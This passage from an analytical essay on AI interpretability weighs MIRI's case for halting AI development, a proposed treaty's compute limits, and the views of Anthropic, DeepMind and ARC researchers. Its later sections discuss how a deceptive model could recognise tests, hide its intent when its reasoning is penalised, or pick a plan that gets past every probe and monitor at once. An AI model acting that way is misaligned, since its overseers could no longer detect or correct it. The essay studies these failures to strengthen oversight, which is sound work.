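By the same reasoning, a regulator could not assess a company's claim that its probe found no deception. Interpretability would help with this problem mainly by producing theories whose predictions other people could test.

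Yudkowsky and Soares also say that grantmakers can tell good interpretability research from bad. This is consistent with Soares's view of regulators, because a grantmaker judges whether researchers have explained part of an existing network, which experiments can test, while a regulator has to judge whether a plan will work on an AI that does not exist yet.

One objection is that regulators approve medicines based on trials, without a full theory of how the medicines work. Soares's argument about the first critical try suggests he would answer that if a trial gives an AI a real chance to take over and it does, nobody can try again. A commenter on his essay objected to the idea that AI "used to be a science". The commenter thought it strange to say that AI became less scientific once researchers had real machine intelligence to study, when earlier theories had depended largely on the status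 of whoever proposed them.

Soares would rather the world stopped AI development entirely and looked for another route to a good future, such as *uploading* (running human minds on computers). Using interpretability to help make AI a science again is his second choice, and he supports it only if something prevents that science from causing a catastrophe first.

### MIRI's own work on legible systems

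MIRI has itself tried to make AI easier to understand. In a 2018 account of its research directions, Soares described a search for new foundations for optimisation that would be transparent and easier to align from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent. Most interpretability research instead tries to decode networks that have already been trained. MIRI also decided to keep most of its new results private by default, more than four years before Soares urged interpretability researchers to be cautious. At the end of 2020, it reported that progress had been too slow and that it was moving away from this line of research.

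In November 2021 MIRI announced the Visible Thoughts Project, offering $200,000 in prizes for the first parts of a new dataset and a further $1 million for anyone who could produce it on a large scale. Contributors would write long interactive stories, like those in a text adventure game, along with the thoughts behind each passage. A model trained on these stories would write out its thoughts before continuing the plot, so that people could read and perhaps change them. MIRI hypothesized that this would make language models easier to understand.

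About two months later, Google researchers showed that large models could solve harder problems when prompted with examples of written reasoning. Developers now train models to reason in words without a million dollars' worth of annotated stories. The project is good evidence that MIRI's leaders saw promise in readable reasoning. However, a model trained to write plausible thoughts won't necessarily act on them.

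### Interpretability under MIRI's proposed agreement

MIRI's governance researchers have drafted rules for the kind of halt Soares imagines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop progress toward superintelligence, potentially for decades. Soares gave feedback on the proposal, but according to the acknowledgements, this doesn't necessarily mean he endorses it.

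The research rules do not mention interpretability. They restrict only research that would materially advance AI toward superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify, so most interpretability would remain legal. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that other research could continue, and lists research into the safe design of superhuman minds as one purpose of the halt.

Some interpretability research could still fall under the restrictions. They cover training methods that would significantly increase a general-purpose AI's capabilities or dramatically reduce the computing power needed to develop one. A new probe would normally be allowed, but a discovery about how networks store concepts would be restricted if it cut the computing power needed for training to a tenth. An international technical body would classify restricted research as *controlled*, which could continue under monitoring,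 or *banned*, which nobody could conduct, fund, teach or publish. For the most dangerous results, the law would then require the discretion that Soares asked of researchers.

An earlier draft treaty in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* is stricter. Its *Article VIII* restricts any improvement to the methods for creating frontier models that would make the models more capable or AI development more efficient. This would probably cover using sparse autoencoders to halve a model's training data, as researchers at Tianjin University and Alibaba did in 2026. It also restricts research into kinds of AI other than machine learning, so it might well have covered MIRI's own 2018 search for an alternative to gradient descent.

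The agreement's limits on training could affect interpretability researchers more often than its research rules. It measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic:

- Training runs below $10^{22}$ FLOP would need no approval.
- Larger runs would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and could use only techniques on an approved list.
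- Further training of models that already existed would be illegal above $10^{23}$ FLOP, and any other training above $10^{24}$.

Researchers who only record a model's activations are not training it, so these limits would not stop them. They would still have to use a monitored facility if they needed more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. But natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into English, require researchers to train two copies of the model they are studying. A common estimate of the computation needed to train a model with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens is

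$$C \approx 6ND$$

For a copy with 100 billion parameters, researchers would need approval after about 17 billion tokens and would have to stop after about 170 billion. The technical body could grant exemptions for activities it considered safe. The draft lists safety evaluations as an example, and interpretability researchers would have a strong case for similar treatment.

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, hope that oversight could stop dangerous work while enabling beneficial research, but judge that defining and prohibiting the dangerous research would take significant effort. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, leaves open what to prohibit and lists 28 ways to check compliance. An interpretability team could face close scrutiny even if all its work were legal, because Scher counts organisations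 as high-risk if their legitimate work resembles restricted research. The team might have to accept resident auditors, AI systems that review its code, and checks on controlled research before publication.

Limiting chips would not be enough to contain a dangerous insight. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing power for about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He considers such small clusters effectively undetectable. If developers could exploit an interpretability result with as little computing power, publishing it could undermine the halt.

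Interpretability might also help enforce the agreement. Scher points out that AI systems used to review code must not secretly sabotage the review, and researchers could look for signs of sabotage in the systems' activations. Under the agreement, inspectors could obtain copies of a model during an approved training run and pause the run if they found worrying capabilities or behaviour. The draft leaves the monitoring methods for later, but readings from inside the model would be an obvious source of evidence.

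An alarm can justify stopping even if the tool misses a great deal. A reassuring reading would be much weaker evidence, because it can justify going ahead only if the tool misses almost nothing. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions only under conditions such as a years-long record of solving alignment problems and an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. This is close to the scientific consensus that Soares wants regulators to rely on.

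### Whether the position is coherent

Yudkowsky and Soares want more money for interpretability, Soares wants researchers to keep some results private, and both want AI development to stop. These aims are fairly compatible if the halt comes first. MIRI predicts extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's technical understanding, so better understanding is one thing that could eventually change that prediction.

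A halt would also stop models from becoming more complex while researchers tried to understand them. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that the field is 1/50 of the way there if they are optimistic, and 1/5,000 if they are pessimistic. If its understanding doubled every two years (an invented rate) and the distance it had to cover stayed the same, the field would need about 11 years from the optimistic guess and 25 from the pessimistic one. Someone with their view might therefore want a halt that lasts for decades. If each new generation of models increased the distance as fast as the field advanced, researchers would never catch up.

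Without a halt, the aims conflict, because Soares expects a successful field to improve capabilities before it makes AI safe, and a billion dollars would presumably speed up both. In 2023 he thought the big capability gains were not yet close. That is a good reason to fund the field at first, but it becomes weaker as the field succeeds. The supplement repeats the billion-dollar recommendation without requiring recipients to keep dangerous results private. Adding that requirement would make the position more consistent.

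Secrecy also makes Soares's standard of understanding harder to meet. Rival teams can test each other's theories only if they can see enough of each other's work, and regulators can't follow a scientific consensus that forms in private. A network of trusted researchers could include rivals, but outsiders would have to accept its conclusions without being able to check them. The agreement's technical body could partly solve this by examining controlled research without making it public.

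A halt could also leave the field short of money. Anthropic and Google DeepMind fund much of the leading interpretability research, and they would have less reason to if they could no longer build stronger models. Governments would probably have to replace that funding. Many AI researchers would also be out of work. Scher informally estimates that frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, which was set up to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work and has operated since 1994. A similar programme could pay people who used to make AI more capable to study the models they had already built.

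## Can interpretability help as one safeguard among several?

Yudkowsky and Soares would halt AI development before anyone relied on interpretability, but development continues, and AI companies already use the interpretability tools they have. The main reply to them is that interpretability doesn't have to make superintelligence safe by itself. A tool that misses a lot may still catch problems that other safeguards miss. How much it adds depends mostly on whether it fails for the same reasons they do.

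### Anthropic's check-ups

Dario Amodei (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, set out the most ambitious plan of this kind in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wanted developers to be able to give a model something like a brain scan that would be very likely to find a wide range of faults, including a tendency to deceive people or seek power. Developers would scan the model, train it further to correct any faults they found, and scan it again, much as a doctor might order an MRI before and after prescribing a drug.

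At the time, Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one mid-sized model, though Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts. Anthropic had also run an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and other teams looked for it. Several teams found it, some with interpretability tools.

Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei bet strongly that within five to ten years (2030 to 2035) it would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI. But he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He hoped that export controls on chips would give democracies a lead of a year or two, and that they could use part of it to let interpretability catch up. Even if they used two full years, starting in 2027, that time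 would end in 2029, before the earliest date in his longer forecast.

By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had a narrower aim. Lindsey describes work meant to be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months, mainly catching misalignment that isn't stated in a model's output and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. These are valuable checks, but they mostly start from behaviour that somebody already finds suspicious. To rely on a check that finds no problems, a company would also have to know how often such checks miss them, and researchers can measure that only for problems they already know about.

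Amodei has changed his mind about the time available. In 2025 he compared AI progress to a bus that people could steer but not stop. In September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called for slower progress in capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, he wrote that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He also announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. The delay is far short of the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want, but Amodei shares their premise that safety research needs time it would not otherwise get.

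### Nanda's case for a portfolio

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. In 2025, writing in a personal capacity, he argued that no current line of research, whether on models' internals or their behaviour, would produce highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence. He suggested that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. Wiblin summarises the change in Nanda's view of his field as going from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

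Nanda was rejecting an argument he had once accepted, that people must rely on reading an AI's thoughts because these are much harder to fake than its behaviour. He objects that the argument holds behavioural tests to a strict standard and then forgets to apply it to interpretability, which has problems just as deep:

- The tools make errors, and researchers can misread the features they find.
- Nobody has an independent record of what a model is really computing, so researchers have to judge their progress by stand-ins.
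- Nanda guesses that deception would be in the tidier part of a network and not in its long tail of special cases, but he can't be sure.
- Most of the best results come from small or outdated models. Scaling them up will probably take a lot of AI labour, which adds another source of error.
- A clever AI might learn to arrange its computations so that the tools can't read them.

He is more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned than to show that it isn't. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 per cent of models are misaligned, and that a tool flags half of those and 1 per cent of the rest. A flagged model then has about an 85 per cent chance of being misaligned, while a model that passes still has about a 5 per cent chance.

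One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could get round this by running only that part and leaving out whatever was hidden in the rest. Another researcher replied that explanations so far had captured at most about 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts of models they were meant to explain. Nanda added that the understood part might also hide something, because the exact strengths of its features could carry information that their labels leave out.

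In his portfolio, probes would run first because they take little compute, and a more demanding check would follow when they fired. Other tools would support behavioural tests. For example, researchers could change whether a model believes it is being tested, as Anthropic later did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They could also use interpretability to suggest explanations for strange behaviour, then check those explanations by other means so that they wouldn't have to trust the tool completely. The behavioural tests would include giving a model fake opportunities to misbehave, editing its written reasoning, and asking many copies of it the same question while they can't coordinate their answers.

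Nanda thought that, for the first AIs powerful enough to transform society, monitoring the chain of thought was probably a better place to start than interpretability. That was reasonable in 2025, but the leading models' chains of thought have since become less informative, so interpretability may matter more as one of several safeguards than he expected.

### What three imperfect safeguards add up to

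Suppose a company has three safeguards, such as a probe, a monitor that reads the chain of thought and a behavioural test, and that each misses 10 per cent of dangerous cases. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss the same case is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

or 0.1 per cent, which happens to be Nanda's tentative standard. If one cause is behind every failure, all three miss the same cases, and together they are no better than one.

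Most real combinations will be somewhere in between. Let $c$ be the share of cases in which a common cause defeats every safeguard, and suppose that the remaining failures are independent. For each safeguard to miss 10 per cent overall, it must miss a fraction $r$ of the other cases, and the chance that all three miss becomes

$$c + (1-c)\,r^3, \qquad r = \frac{0.1-c}{1-c}$$

| Cases in which one cause defeats all three | Cases that all three miss |
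|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% |

A common cause of failure that operates in only one case in a hundred raises the share of missed cases about elevenfold, to 1.1 per cent. Adding a fourth safeguard of the same quality, with the same common cause, would reduce that share only to 1.0 per cent. Without a common cause, it would reduce the share tenfold. A tool that misses half of all dangerous cases, but for reasons unrelated to the other safeguards' failures, would halve the number that get through. This is the best argument for including interpretability even when it is less accurate than the alternatives.

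How the safeguards are arranged also matters. The figure of 0.1 per cent assumes that every safeguard examines every case and that any one of them can raise the alarm. In an arrangement like Nanda's, which uses fewer resources, the second check runs only when the first one fires. Three such checks, each catching 90 per cent of what reaches it, would together catch only 73 per cent, though false alarms would be much rarer. A company that uses a probe to decide what deserves a closer look has to set it to fire very readily, because cases the probe misses never reach the better tools.

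Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has a similar structure. Anthropic judges it very unlikely that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It supports this with four claims, about its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training processes designed to cause trouble, how it trained the current models, and its assessment of their alignment. The claims about the experiments and the current models' training, taken alone, make such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence, but only if they wouldn't all be wrong together. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which could undermine both the assessment of the current models and the good record of the earlier ones.

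### Why the safeguards might fail together

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence's own intelligence to make the safeguards fail together. If the AI understood how its makers were checking it, it would look for a plan that got past every check. A safeguard's miss rate would then no longer be the chance that it missed the AI's plan. A probe might miss 10 per cent of the plans in a test set, but an AI that could choose its plan would choose one from that 10 per cent that the other safeguards also missed.

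In the discussion of Nanda's argument, one participant was more hopeful and compared safeguards to extra pieces in chess. He could beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, if it started without its queen. Others pointed to a version of Leela, another chess program, that its developers had trained to play without a queen. It reportedly has a rating of 2000 to 2700, depending on the time allowed, which is enough to beat most club players. Someone who had lost to it many times thought it won by leading him into complicated positions where he blundered. A superintelligence that knew about its makers' safeguards would be more like this version of Leela, and it wouldn't have to obey the rules of the game. The participants agreed that any opponent could be beaten with a large enough handicap, but they had no way to tell how large it would have to be.

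Yudkowsky also warns in *AGI Ruin* that a rapid gain in capability could simultaneously break many of the conditions that alignment methods depend on. This wouldn't require the AI to plan around the safeguards. One large jump could change how the model represents deception, so that probes built earlier stop working. The same jump could let the model reason without writing its reasoning down, which would defeat a chain-of-thought monitor, and recognise behavioural tests, which would make them much less informative.

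Claude Mythos 5.2 is a mild example. Its written reasoning and its behaviour in tests were both less informative than those of earlier models, but neither safeguard stopped working, and researchers could still read enough of the model's activations to notice the decline.

### Whether weaker systems would be caught first

If AIs try to deceive their makers before they are good at it, imperfect safeguards will have many chances to catch them. Suppose each attempt has only a 30 per cent chance of detection. After ten independent attempts, the chance that people have caught at least one is

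$$1 - 0.7^{10} \approx 0.97$$

According to Wiblin's account of a later interview, Rohin Shah, who debated the subject with Yudkowsky in 2022, thinks that training naturally leads models to grab short-term reward rather than form the ambitious long-term goals that would make them seek power. He accepts that there is some risk when AIs first become able to take over, but thinks researchers can work on the underlying problems now, including interpretability.

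Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), made a related point in June 2022, in a list of his agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky. He agreed that alignment has to work on the first critical try. But he thought Yudkowsky repeatedly went from this to the much stronger claim that nobody could learn about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano expected researchers to learn a great deal from small-scale versions of alignment problems.

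In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) explains why catching misaligned models early might be less reassuring than it seems. He thinks current models are pretty well aligned. The misaligned ones he and his colleagues at Anthropic have found were easy to recognise, because they wrote down their bad reasoning and misbehaved openly in staged scenarios. He attributes this partly to the characters models imitate. A model of modest ability can play a science fiction villain quite well, but can't convincingly play a superintelligence that is hiding its aims. As models improve, training may start to favour the second kind of character.

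He is most worried about training AIs on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, because acquiring resources and influence would help them succeed. In early 2024 he put the chance of a catastrophic problem from this at 20 to 25 per cent, and in November 2025 he thought developers had barely begun such training. If he is right, safeguards with an excellent record against today's failures could be almost untested against the ones he fears.

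Hubinger still thinks interpretability has an advantage over other safeguards. A more capable model can act aligned more convincingly, so its behaviour becomes harder to judge. He sees no equally basic reason why its thoughts should become harder to read, because a model that is better at acting isn't obviously better at not thinking about the act. Soares would dispute this, since he expects that a capable AI could reach a deceptive result without any recognisably deceptive thought. Hubinger wants researchers to deliberately create misaligned models that only interpretability can expose, and practise fixing them. This would at least show how often deception occurred without recognisably deceptive thoughts in models the researchers knew were misaligned.

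### Agreement on the claims, disagreement on the conclusion

Two months after Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, Victoria Krakovna, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, collected opinions on each of its entries from eight members of the company's alignment team. She published them as *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022). Besides rating the entries, some of the eight wrote comments. This is how the comments on the three main entries about interpretability divide:

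| Entry in *AGI Ruin* | Agree | Mostly agree | Unclear or not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25: Nobody knows what is going on inside the matrices | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 26: Knowing that a system plans to kill everyone doesn't show how to build a stronger one that doesn't | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 27: Training against an interpreted thought also trains against interpretability | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nobody who commented on these entries disagreed with them, but several thought they were misleading. On entry 26, one person hoped that developers who used interpretability to supervise training would never get the medium-strength system that is planning to kill people. Another wrote that clear proof of such a plan in an existing prototype would "massively" change the situation by transforming the debate among researchers, companies and governments. On entry 27, a respondent objected that Yudkowsky makes the deceptive outcome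 sound certain, when training might produce either a deceptive model or an aligned one.

Krakovna noticed the same pattern throughout. People often agreed with an argument as written but not with how much it added to the danger, and she thought she should have asked about the two separately. The team disagreed more sharply about other entries. Two people mostly disagreed with the claim that developers cannot give a system particular inner properties or verify them, because interpretability might provide a way. One person rejected the claim that an AI's concepts would be alien, reasoning that different minds probably divide up the world in similar ways.

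The survey is four years old, and experiments have since answered some of the respondents' doubts. One respondent wasn't sure how much entry 27 would matter in practice, and the team listed this as something to investigate. In 2025, OpenAI's experiments showed that models can learn to hide their intent when developers penalise their written reasoning. In a later note, Krakovna guessed that the team's overall opinions had probably not changed much, or had moved slightly towards disagreement with Yudkowsky. She added that models' ability to deceive seemed to lag a bit behind their usefulness for alignment research.

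Some of interpretability's harshest critics have no connection with MIRI. In 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a safety researcher in France, reviewed the proposed ways interpretability might reduce risk and rejected nearly all of them. He thought that detecting deception from a model's internals was out of reach, and that simpler methods could achieve most of the other aims. He also complained that interpretability attracted too many newcomers to AI safety, when he thought governance and conceptual work were more urgent. His argument was largely about priorities, so a better behavioural test would strengthen it without strengthening Yudkowsky's argument about repair.

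Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott criticised mechanistic interpretability in 2025 for trying to explain models from the bottom up. They think a terabyte-sized system is unlikely to have an explanation short enough for a person to follow. They want researchers to study AI as people study weather and minds, through large-scale patterns. Hendrycks helped develop *representation engineering*, which monitors and steers models using directions in their activations that correspond to traits such as honesty. He objects to one way of reading a network, but Yudkowsky and Soares's main objections would also apply to the method he prefers. Nanda has said he would be shocked if probes could detect deception with more than 99 per cent confidence in unfamiliar situations on new generations of models.

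A researcher who works on containing untrustworthy AIs also replied to Nanda, saying that developers may need to convince other people that they have found deception, as well as find it. This researcher doubted that evidence from inside a model would be persuasive. The DeepMind respondent who expected proof of a murderous plan to transform the debate had assumed that the proof would be conclusive. A rival company or a sceptical government could dismiss a probability from a probe much more easily than a recording of the AI attempting something terrible.

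### Leaving the research to AI

If people can't develop good enough tools in time, AI systems might do it for them. Nanda explicitly excluded this possibility from his pessimism. He felt that thousands of years' worth of interpretability research by brilliant AIs in a data centre was too far outside experience for him to reason about. Such AIs might inspect every feature in a model one by one, or find a method nobody has thought of. He thought AI help with research or monitoring was basically the only route to high reliability, provided that people could align or control the AIs well enough to trust their work.

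In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Jacob Steinhardt (2026) describes a concrete version. His team at Transluce, the laboratory behind the 9.11 repair, plans to train an AI assistant on a huge collection of experiments on another model. The assistant would then practise on oversight tasks with verified answers, and finally learn to answer questions in plain English. People could ask it whether the other model has an objective that it wouldn't admit to. Verified answers to that question are scarce, so the assistant would have to generalize from questions with known answers. The same difficulty led ARC to its puzzle about the diamond and the doctored camera. Steinhardt wants the assistant to turn each question into a criterion that people can test, and to produce data that meets it, so that they don't have to take its word.

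ARC is now trying to calculate how often a model will fail. Testers who run a model a million times without seeing a catastrophe can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below three in a million. That would still allow up to 3,000 catastrophes in a billion uses. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a hoped-for alternative. Researchers would detect structure as training adds it to the model, and use it to estimate the probability of catastrophic failure without needing to see one. They would then train the model to lower the estimate.

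The last step resembles training against a detector, so ARC's plan needs estimates that stay accurate when a model is trained against them. This is a much higher standard than a method would have to meet to be useful as one safeguard among several.

Hubinger strongly supports using AI for alignment research but gives several reasons not to wait for it. People will probably still have to do much of the work when the hard problems arrive. The AIs doing the research will also need to be aligned, which may require solving some of those problems first. Developers who haven't worked on the problems themselves won't know what to ask for or how to judge the results. If developers are racing each other, there may also be too little time left at the end. He wants a second layer of defence as well, with measures that make it difficult for a misaligned AI to sabotage the research it is doing.

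In 2022 Christiano already expected AI systems to contribute meaningfully to alignment research before they became catastrophically dangerous, and he thought Yudkowsky underestimated how much easier it is to check a good idea than to come up with one. By November 2026 he had joined OpenAI's board. Speaking for himself, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that month that there was about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He hopes that AIs will work out the solution while they are rapidly improving one another. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, paraphrases him as giving a 50 per cent chance of disaster if developers press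 ahead as fast as they can.

The arithmetic for combining safeguards also applies to these odds. If three independent approaches each had a 40 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be 78 per cent. If all three depended on the same assumption, such as the honesty of the AIs doing the research, that chance could be as low as 40 per cent. Christiano wants developers to pause progress in algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, because otherwise they might be unable to slow down when they saw something going wrong.

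Yudkowsky is much less hopeful. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records a public debate in August 2026 between him and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of the UK AI Security Institute and now chief scientist of a new organisation called Resolution. Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligence to be "kind of beyond the reach" of current human institutions and anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

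Soares objects to relying on AIs to do interpretability research because they would be able to improve capabilities first. As with human researchers, it would be easier to confirm that they had improved a model's performance than that they were right about its aims. METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks is consistent with this, since success is easiest to measure on such tasks.

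Developers could help interpretability catch up with AI capabilities by choosing what their AIs work on. If AI made every kind of research ten times as productive, interpretability would advance faster, but so would the models researchers were trying to interpret. If a company instead assigned most of its AI researchers to interpretability and held back its next model, it could narrow the gap. Hubinger asks for this kind of focus on the hard parts of alignment. A company that held back alone would give its competitors time to catch up, so it would need either a comfortable lead or an agreement that its competitors would do the same.
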